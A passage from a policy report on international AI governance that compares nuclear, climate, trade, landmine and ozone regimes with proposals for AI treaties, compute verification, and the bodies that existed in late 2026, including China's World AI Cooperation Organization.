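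Iraq exposed a weakness in the inspections. It belonged to the NPT and let inspectors into its declared sites, but it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then developed a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, including undeclared sites, but states can choose whether to accept it. In 2003, the agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The report was right, but it didn't prevent the American invasion later that year.

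In North Korea, detection worked but enforcement failed. In 1992, inspectors found that their measurements didn't match the government's account of its plutonium, and North Korea refused them further access. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors. The deal broke down in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

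A reward can fail if the other side withdraws it, as happened with Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on uranium enrichment and closer inspection. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran then exceeded the limits, eventually enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and reduced the inspectors' access.

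In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. In early 2026 inspectors still hadn't been able to verify what had happened to the uranium.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa gave up its weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that it had done so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the spread, but alliances and the cost of building a bomb also discouraged states from getting weapons.

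Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that the nuclear-armed states had a common interest in preventing others from getting nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to govern. In AI, by contrast, the United States and China are mostly worried about each other. States with weaker AI industries might also use inspections to learn technical secrets, as some states are believed to have done through the IAEA.

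### Nordhaus's climate club

A club is a small group of states that adopt strict rules among themselves and may reward members or penalise outsiders. In Nordhaus's version, members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax or tradable permits. They put a tariff of a few per cent on everything they import from non-members.

The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into a product. Taxing only the carbon content would put little pressure on many countries, because most of their emissions come from things they don't export. The United States, for example, exported less than 1% of the electricity it generated.

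Nordhaus modeled whether tariffs on non-members would persuade 15 countries and regions to join a climate agreement, testing four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. None joined without a tariff. At $12.50 or $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of 2–3% was enough to get all or nearly all of them to join. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region.

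The United States illustrates how the incentives work. Suppose the price is $25 and all other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion:

- As a member, it would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders.
- It would also avoid a loss of $15.6 billion from other members' tariffs on its exports.
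- It would still bear the $8.2 billion net cost of joining, and 36.7 + 15.6 − 8.2 = 44.1.

A higher carbon price makes joining the club more expensive, while a given tariff costs an outsider about the same as before, so at some point countries prefer to pay the tariff. At medium tariffs, so few countries joined with a target of $100 that the average carbon price worldwide was lower than with a target of $50.

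These results depend on outsiders accepting the tariffs without retaliating. Nordhaus proposes changing international trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but outsiders would have to agree to that change or obey it. In 2012 the EU postponed a carbon charge on international flights after 26 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, threatened to retaliate.

In *Boon or Bane*, Hagen and Schneider model a climate club whose members impose tariffs on outsiders, and they let the outsiders retaliate with tariffs of their own. Below a certain size, the club breaks up because retaliation hurts its members more than their tariffs help them. Above that size, tariffs can help it grow. In a summary of their later study, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, they add that a club needs both Europe and the United States for its sanctions to work.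 Even a club that grows may cause large losses by disrupting trade.

Hagen's *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* cites more encouraging results from Christoph Böhringer and colleagues. In their model, trade measures improved the prospects for cooperation even when outsiders could retaliate, but the researchers didn't test whether each member would want to stay in the coalition.

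Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example, not a ready-made treaty, and warns that it could damage the trading system. His model also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, beyond which damage becomes unlimited, so it is a poor guide for frontier AI if a single AI system trained outside the club could cause a disaster.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation meets a minimum standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other AI inputs.

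The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and American regulators can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if the government's oversight falls short. Few governments want their airlines to lose access to such a large market, so the organization doesn't need to punish anyone itself.

The rules would start with national licences. As one option, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence to develop or deploy any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. AI companies would also need licences, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Those data centres couldn't rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

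Each country's regulator would inspect the companies there, and the international body would inspect the regulators. This would keep foreign inspectors away from the leading companies' secrets. A country that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the international body to monitor its companies instead.

Certification could also require a country to write the import and export bans into its own law. Governments often leave sanctions to others because they are costly to impose. Under this rule, enforcement would be the default, and a government would have to change its law to stop it. But if one of the biggest markets left, the other members might drop their bans too.

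A few governments with large markets, or with control over something AI developers need, would have to start the organisation. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that a few major states could begin and use trade to bring in the rest. The full proposal would give governments six months after a summit to agree on the structure, but not on the standards.

The supporters of the September 2026 call might have enough leverage to begin without the United States and China. The EU is a huge market for AI companies. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But ASML relies on American components, and the American government could threaten the organisation's supporters as it threatened supporters of the shipping plan. Hagen and Schneider's models suggest that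 a small club would suffer badly.

The import ban would be hard to apply. Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell whether a foreign engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban limited to AI models and cloud services would be more practical, but it would put less pressure on countries that don't export them.

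Market access may also be too weak a reward to persuade states to accept very strict rules. A company might accept safety tests to keep its European customers, but a government that saw AI as vital to its security probably wouldn't stop training it to keep market access. The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for the military or intelligence services, so a state could move its most dangerous work into those programs.

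### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty, published in November, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until it could be done safely, which they think could take decades.

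The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold the first seats on its executive council. The treaty would set two thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit equals the threshold at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence. It is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it. People could keep using existing models.

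The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one, above which training would be banned. A small hidden cluster could therefore do some unapproved training, but it would take years to train a banned model.

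A limit on computing power isn't enough on its own, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit four years from now would be as capable as one trained today with 81 (3⁴) times as much computing power. The treaty would therefore ban some AI research too, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

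The two leading governments would need enough leverage to get every other state to join. Scher and colleagues think the two governments could persuade most states through their influence and by offering security and access to permitted AI, with sanctions used on some of the others. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting its work.

This treaty would not achieve the same result if a smaller group started it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

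The most obvious objection is that neither government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist, but expect this to change if leaders believe the risk of extinction is even 10%. They also propose starting with transparency measures and adding stricter rules in stages. Their plan depends on persuading both governments of the danger, since no trade penalty could force the two largest AI powers to join. Chatham House's doubt that China would let outsiders see its training processes applies fully to this plan.

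Others object to how the treaty would measure danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that thresholds based on computing power are a poor guide to risk because the relationship between computing power and risk keeps changing. Scher and colleagues address this kind of concern by setting the limits low and allowing the coalition to adjust them. A low limit is safer, but it stops more harmless work and makes the treaty harder for states to accept.

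A system that monitors chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues concede this, but think that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more. That argument is much weaker for anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close.

They also warn that delay could make the treaty unworkable. If existing models could do much of the work of AI research, members would have to control how people use those models as well as how companies train new ones. By October 2026, METR was already assessing how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic.

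### What inspectors could check today

AI chips are easier to track than most software because they are expensive and come from few manufacturers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Inspectors could compare chip sales with the number of chips in declared data centres, and look for undeclared data centres using electricity use, satellite images and tips from whistleblowers.

Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to account for. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that can estimate which country its chips are in. This could help an honest owner prove where its chips are, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, so they want intelligence agencies and police to find existing chips.

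Inspectors can find a chip without knowing what it is being used for. Scher and colleagues say they would probably need continuing physical access while engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. Occasional visits wouldn't be enough, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s running at half speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. The IAEA, by contrast, aims to detect the diversion of even the most sensitive nuclear material within about a month.

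Inspectors would also have to tell training apart from ordinary use. This has become harder because much of training is now reinforcement learning, which involves running a model many times and rewarding its better answers. Much of that work looks like serving customers. Developers can also split a training run across several sites, so inspectors would need to combine records from all of them.

In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify AI agreements. These included security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Using several at once would make cheating harder, but the researchers stressed that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined cheater.

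Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, the inspectors would need access that neither a company nor its government could withdraw.

Some violations might leave nothing to find from abroad. Scientists detected illegal production of a banned CFC in eastern China because monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan picked up the gas. A secret training run releases no such gas, and its main product is a file that fits on a portable drive. Current methods could probably support an agreement to declare large data centres and check how many chips they contain. But a ban on large training runs would need inspectors inside those data centres and good intelligence about undeclared ones.

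## What happens when governance is left to several bodies

At the end of 2026, no international organisation had the right to inspect an AI data centre. Governments had instead divided smaller jobs, such as assessing evidence and comparing test methods, among at least eight bodies and agreements. There are good arguments for keeping this arrangement.

### Why many bodies might do better

Much of the academic case for having many bodies comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom studied "polycentric governance", in which several bodies make their own decisions but take account of each other by competing, making agreements or settling disputes. This distinguishes it from fragmented governance, in which the bodies ignore each other.

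In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones, Ostrom's teams compared departments of different sizes. They never found a large department that did better than smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods at direct services such as patrols and answering calls. Large units were better at running radio dispatch and crime laboratories. The best size therefore depended on the job, and a metropolitan area could have one laboratory and many patrol forces. By the same reasoning, governments could share an expensive laboratory for testing frontier models but keep separate rules on hiring software.

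Separate bodies can also try different rules. Suppose nobody knows which of five rules will work, and each has a 30% chance. A single body that picks one will succeed 30% of the time. If five bodies each try a different rule, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

But the typical state is no better off at first, because its own rule still has only a 30% chance of working. It gains only if somebody compares the results and the other bodies copy the rule that worked. The experiments also have to do limited harm when they fail, as when a bad rule on hiring software harms people in one country. A bad rule on frontier models could harm everyone.

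A small group can move first and let others join later. In 1985 France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed at Schengen to abolish checks at their shared borders. They did this outside the European Community, where Britain and others opposed the idea. The EU took over the arrangement in 1999, and it now covers 29 countries. Most of them had to accept rules that the first five had written, so moving first is also a way to gain influence.

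*Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, applies similar thinking to AI. It draws on 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, and recommends cooperation in specific domains before any comprehensive agreement on broad principles, in the hope that practical results in one domain will make governments more willing to cooperate in the next.

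In a 2009 paper on climate change, Ostrom argued that cities and regions shouldn't wait for a global treaty, but she acknowledged that this approach has problems such as inconsistent policies, free riding, and polluters moving to places with weaker rules. Many of her best examples involved farmers or fishers who knew each other and could see who was taking too much. Neither governments nor rival companies can easily monitor an AI company's training runs.

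### How rich states moved patents into trade law

States can go forum shopping only if there is another forum to go to, or if they have enough support to create one.

In the early 1980s the main forum for patents was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. Developing countries, which were a majority there, wanted more freedom to override foreign patents, while rich countries wanted stronger protection. Talks on revising the main patent treaty failed. WIPO's treaties also had no effective penalties, and dozens of countries did not grant patents on medicines at all.

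American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, pressed their government to raise the issue in trade talks instead. Unlike WIPO, trade negotiators could offer access to rich countries' markets in return for stricter patent rules. The United States also used threats, and in 1988 it put 100% tariffs on about $39 million of Brazilian goods because Brazil did not protect drug patents.

The resulting agreement, TRIPS, took effect with the WTO in 1995. Members have to grant patents that last at least 20 years in nearly all fields of technology, and a government that breaks the rules can face trade retaliation. Poorer countries got extra time to comply.

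Developing countries then turned to forum shopping themselves. With the help of health campaigners, they raised concerns about the cost of patented HIV drugs at the World Health Organization and in UN human rights bodies. This helped them win a 2001 declaration in which WTO members confirmed that governments may override patents to protect public health. The United States responded by writing stricter patent terms into bilateral trade deals, where it negotiated with one country at a time.

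Both sides made use of having several bodies, but the United States gained more from it. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states usually do, because they have the means to abandon a forum and start another, while weaker states have to rebuild their coalition each time. The patent case fits this argument well, but centralisation also helped the rich countries, which moved the issue into the WTO because it was a strong body.

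### How campaigners got a ban on landmines

The landmine ban is the best-known case of forum shopping by states and groups with less power. In the mid-1990s, governments discussed anti-personnel mines under the same consensus-based convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. In May 1996 they agreed to some restrictions but not a ban.

Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa that October, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return within 14 months to sign a treaty. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and pulled out when it didn't get them. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India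 and Pakistan never did.

The treaty still seems to have had an effect. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. The *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly report by the campaign for the ban, recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about 9 a day in 2013. These figures include casualties from other explosives left over from wars, and some of the fall came from wars ending and from clearance work that might have happened anyway. By 2024 the number had risen to about 17 a day, partly because of the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

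Russia, which was never bound by the treaty, has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. All five withdrawals had taken effect by late February 2026. Ukraine is also a member, but the treaty doesn't let a state complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict. Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no clause that allows this.

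The campaigners got their ban on mines years earlier than they could have under a consensus rule, and most of the members have kept to it. But the states along the Russian border kept to it only while they felt safe enough without mines. States that agree to strict limits on frontier AI without the United States and China could face pressure to abandon them much sooner, because a rival's advantage in AI may grow in months.

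### When two treaties pull in opposite directions

Separate bodies can also unintentionally work against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which the Kyoto Protocol then listed among the greenhouse gases to limit.

Switching to HFCs helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. Over a century, a kilogram of the most common HFC in car air conditioners causes about 1,400 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, but the chemical it replaced causes over 10,000 times as much. A single environmental body might well have made the same choice in 1987, but moving on from HFCs to something better took too long.

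The climate treaties also interfered with the ozone treaty. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer, produce a very strong greenhouse gas called HFC-23 as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying this waste. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, so owners had a reason to make more HCFC-22, which the Montreal Protocol was trying to phase out. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

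Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the Montreal Protocol should cover HFCs too. India and several other countries objected that HFCs didn't harm the ozone layer and belonged under the climate treaties, where developing countries had no binding limits. Governments took seven years to settle this, adopting an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 that took effect in 2019. It should cut the use of HFCs by more than 80% over about 30 years and avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

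The overlap between the treaties gave opponents an argument for delay, but it also gave supporters a second forum. The Montreal Protocol was a good one because it already had universal membership, a fund for poorer countries and an industry used to replacing chemicals.

### AI's bodies in late 2026

| Body or agreement | Who takes part | Task | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly assessment of the evidence | None |
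| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Members of the Council, the EU and invited outsiders | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those that ratify, once five have done so |
| OECD principles | The OECD's 38 members and several others | Shared principles and policy data | Recommendation |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments, with companies taking part | Code of conduct for developers | Voluntary |
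| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members | Compare ways of testing models | None |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Common evaluation framework, incident reporting | Political promise |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Training, technology sharing, aligning standards | Treaty, awaiting ratifications |

The UN bodies have the widest membership and some of the weakest powers. The General Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The experts serve in a personal capacity. They can describe policy options but can't tell governments what to do.

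The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table with detailed duties. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), a law journal's introduction to it, calls it the first global binding treaty on AI and says it takes a risk-based approach and provides remedies for people whose rights AI has violated. "Global" and "binding" were both premature, since most of the signatories are European and the treaty hasn't entered into force. The treaty mainly covers AI that public authorities use, and each member can choose how to deal with private companies. It excludes national defence, and members can exempt national security.

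The OECD and the G7 work closely together. Since 2025, for example, companies have been able to report to the OECD on how they follow the G7's code of conduct, though they face no penalty if they don't.

The safety institutes are government teams that test AI models or develop ways to test them. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU launched their network in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have run joint tests to find out why two teams can get different results from the same model. This work is narrow, but any future agreement that relied on test results would need it.

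The Paris Declaration repeats the Paris Call of November with a longer list of governments. Canada's version names six, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. Developers commit to having ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practice, which gives the companies a lot of discretion.

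### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's government presented its July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the countries that signed the founding agreement a year later. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that the total had reached 38 by mid-August.

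*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, lists 37 of WAICO's members. It places 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). It also repeats a Chinese estimate that they account for nearly half of the world's land and population, but their share of the population is roughly 40%, and more than a third of those people live in China.

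Hárs (2026) notes in *WAICO emerges* that no EU member was among WAICO's original signatories and that the United States, Japan, South Korea and Australia also stayed out. Among the BRICS emerging economies, India was the most striking absence, and Hárs suggests that Pakistan's membership was one reason. Ten African states signed at first, which Hárs finds surprisingly few given China's influence in Africa.

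Magliveras describes the agreement's terms in some detail. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its main functions are to:

- match members that need AI technology with others that can supply it;
- help members build their own expertise;
- align members' strategies, rules and technical standards;
- encourage research and open-source AI;
- promote global governance that converges with the UN's work.

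None of these functions involves inspecting a company or limiting what a member can build. Magliveras raises the possibility that the organisation could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, but a member that disliked such principles could leave on a year's notice.

The organisation has a Council, where members make decisions, and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its yearly session. It can also admit observers and create subsidiary bodies, so the organisation could add technical committees later without amending its treaty.

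Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to make a decision. They should seek consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough if the 29 original signatories were the members. It would take 14, because 20 members would have to be present and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. With 38 members, 26 would have to be present and 18 votes would be enough. These figures assume that everyone present votes yes or no, so abstentions would lower the number of votes needed.

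China has no veto under this rule, although it could still have a lot of influence as the founder, the host and probably a major funder. Members pay yearly dues based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The organisation can also earn income from projects and accept money from companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort its aims. These other sources make it less dependent on any one government, but AI companies could end up funding an organisation that helps to align AI standards.

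In November, China became the first member to ratify the agreement. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, then said that China would push to get the organisation running, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Magliveras points out that if the organisation opened with the minimum of three members, two would be enough for a meeting. If one of those two abstained, the other could decide alone.

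Critics disagree about how much the organisation matters. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, collects several views. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, sees the organisation as part of a Chinese effort to build parallel institutions in which state control of information is normal. Caster thinks it can succeed without replacing existing forums, because it can train officials, set technical standards and build networks, and its members can then argue for China's approach elsewhere.

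Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank, thinks people have been too quick to treat it as a rule-making body. So far it seems to her mostly to group together projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks Chinese standards may spread more through cheap Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents.

Blablová's reading fits the evidence so far somewhat better. The clearest promise made around the launch came from China itself, which pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China could provide those without a new organisation. But this doesn't rule out Caster's concern, which is about effects too slow to expect within a few months.

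Blablová also thinks the organisation could improve safety by pushing for stricter testing. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into giving harmful answers than comparable Western ones. These Chinese models are spreading quickly, so stricter testing would benefit many people.

China's creation of the AI organisation counts as forum shopping, which includes founding a new forum. Hárs notes that China has set up parallel institutions before, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, when Western governments refused to give up control of existing ones. But Hárs considers the AI organisation somewhat different because no existing organisation regulated AI. China also hasn't left the AI forums it belonged to, and it continues to support the UN's work.

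The American government has put more pressure on countries to pick a side. Stanciuc reports that, as China's organisation grew, Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they couldn't belong to both camps. Some countries already do, including Kenya and South Africa, which joined China's organisation and also signed the September call for control of frontier models. Kenya also helped to found the network of safety institutes. Taking part in both camps is sensible for a country that needs both training places and a voice in safety testing.

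### Strengthening old bodies or founding a new one

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued in *Global AI governance* (2024) that governments should strengthen the existing bodies and the links between them. They called these bodies a weak regime complex but saw them as a promising start. They doubted that an ambitious new institution was realistic, because AI had become central to competition between states, many international institutions already worked badly, and governments disagreed about priorities. They also thought that several bodies could adapt more easily as the technology changed, and that progress in one could encourage progress in others.

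Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, makes the opposite case in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Huang argues that fragmented rules let developers move to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, impose conflicting duties on companies that operate in several countries, and leave some risks uncovered. Huang proposes a treaty body that could set binding safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology to poorer countries. Huang calls this body the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it would be far stronger than the one governments had signed an agreement to establish eight days earlier.

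Governments created a new AI organisation in a year, so Roberts and colleagues now look too pessimistic about whether that could be done. But the organisation requires little of its members, and the United States stayed out, which supports their view that rivalry would prevent a strong one.

Their own plan has a similar weakness. It is fairly easy to give the OECD more staff or have the safety institutes run more joint tests. But if China and the United States don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres, it makes no difference whether the inspectors would work for an old body or a new one. Huang's three problems are real, but most of the examples are differences between American, Chinese and European law. A new organisation would fix them only if those governments agreed to follow its rules.

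Strengthening the existing bodies seems the better choice for evaluation methods and incident reports, since the institutes and the OECD already have people doing related work. The argument for using an existing body is much weaker for binding verification, because no AI body does anything close to it and governments would have to create most of that capacity from scratch.

### Conflicts, coordination and gaps

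Cihon and colleagues suggested monitoring whether the bodies governing a technology have conflicting rules, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone fills the gaps between them.

The rules have rarely conflicted directly so far, mainly because so few of them are binding. A company can easily follow both the G7's code and the OECD's principles. The HFC case suggests that conflicts may appear later, once governments have acted on the separate rules for some years.

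Different groups of states could come to disagree over open models, which anyone can download and change. China's organisation aims to encourage open-source AI. The Paris signatories warn that people can remove a model's safeguards, and they want to deal with that risk without losing the benefits of open models. These positions are compatible as long as they stay this general, but they would conflict if one group required safeguards that users can't remove while the other paid to spread models without them.

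Coordination is better, at least among the United States' allies. The OECD collects reports on the G7's code, and the Paris signatories want to use the network of safety institutes to make test results easier to compare. China's organisation has promised to cooperate with the UN and other international organisations, but it is too new to have shown what that means. China was not among the network's founders, and the United States hasn't joined China's organisation. Both countries have seats in the UN's dialogue, but that is more a place for speeches than for comparing test results.

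The gaps are the most serious problem. No international body checks whether developers' safety claims are true or has the power to stop a dangerous training run. Several bodies want better reporting of serious incidents, but governments have no common duty to report them. The Paris signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

Military AI is an even larger gap. The UN's panel and dialogue, the Council of Europe's convention and China's organisation all leave it out. The talks on autonomous weapons cover part of it, but not, for example, an army's use of a frontier model to plan cyberattacks or analyse intelligence. A government could therefore join every body in the table and still keep its most dangerous AI work outside all of them.

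## Designs that soften the trade-offs

Governments could fill some of these gaps without creating one powerful agency for all of AI. They can limit what a new body covers, start with a few willing states, or make the rules easier to change. Each choice eases one problem but tends to cause another.

A narrow mandate saves time, but it leaves members with less to bargain over and nobody responsible for problems outside it. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to split military AI into separate treaties on testing standards for autonomous weapons, legal responsibility for them, and limits on their use. A military power that rejected the limits could still ratify the treaty on testing.

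Letting members accept different duties can keep reluctant states inside a single treaty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has a separate protocol for each type of weapon it covers, and a state that joins has to accept only two of these protocols. Governments can therefore choose the ones that restrict them least. One, for example, bans weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, which hardly any army wanted.

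If negotiators assign duties by category, the categories can also go out of date. The 1992 climate convention listed the developed countries that had to do more, and South Korea and Qatar still aren't on the list. An AI treaty could avoid this by tying duties to a measurement, such as the computing power in a country, so a state's duties would grow with its industry.

### Framework conventions in practice

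A framework convention lets governments set up meetings and a secretariat before they agree on strict rules. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which provided for cooperation on research but required no cuts in any chemical. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months later. The Montreal Protocol, which required cuts, followed in September 1987, only 30 months after the convention.

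Agreeing on a broad framework first and adding protocols later has worked more than once. European and North American governments signed a framework on air pollution in 1979 and had added eight protocols by 1999. But Britain, the United States and Poland, all large polluters, stayed out of the first protocol requiring cuts in sulphur emissions. A state can belong to a framework for decades without joining the protocols that would burden it.

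Early choices are also hard to undo. The members of the climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so they have made nearly all their decisions by consensus since their first conference in 1995. Cihon and colleagues trace a similar pattern in the content of treaties. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators copied the targets and timetables of the air pollution agreements, and Kyoto's negotiators copied Montreal. Most countries still use targets and timetables to describe their climate plans under the Paris Agreement, which grew out of the 1992 climate convention.

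A framework convention probably suits a problem that governments don't yet understand well, if they settle the voting rule at the start. If they leave it for later, a state that prefers consensus can block any change to the consensus rule.

### Admitting the committed states first

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that states can get both deep cooperation and broad membership if those that want strict rules begin and the more reluctant ones join later.

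A simplified example shows why the order matters. Suppose five states prefer rules of strictness 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 respectively. If they create a body together and decide by simple majority, they will settle on 6, because three of the five would vote against anything lower and three against anything higher.

Now suppose the two strictest states start alone and choose 8. The other three join one at a time, each when membership at 8 becomes better for it than staying out. All three newcomers would like a weaker rule, but if changing it takes a two-thirds vote, they need four votes and have only three. The body therefore ends up with all five states and a rule of 8. Under a simple majority, the newcomers could bring it back down to 6.

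Political scientists call such a result a structure-induced equilibrium, meaning that the rules for admission and voting keep it stable. Downs and colleagues conclude that the strategy "dramatically mitigates" the trade-off between breadth and depth, and they tested it on the history of the European Union and 20 environmental agreements. The EU is a favourable case, though, because it can offer newcomers access to a huge market, and an organisation with less to offer might stay at two members.

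Latecomers may also reject rules they did not write. In 1970 the six members of the European Community agreed to share access to their fishing waters, just as four countries with rich fishing grounds, including Norway, were applying to join. Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1972, partly because of fishing.

Countries outside an agreement can also create a rival one. The Council of Europe opened a convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001. India declined to join, partly because it had no role in the drafting, and Russia objected to the rules on access to data across borders. Russia then promoted a separate UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

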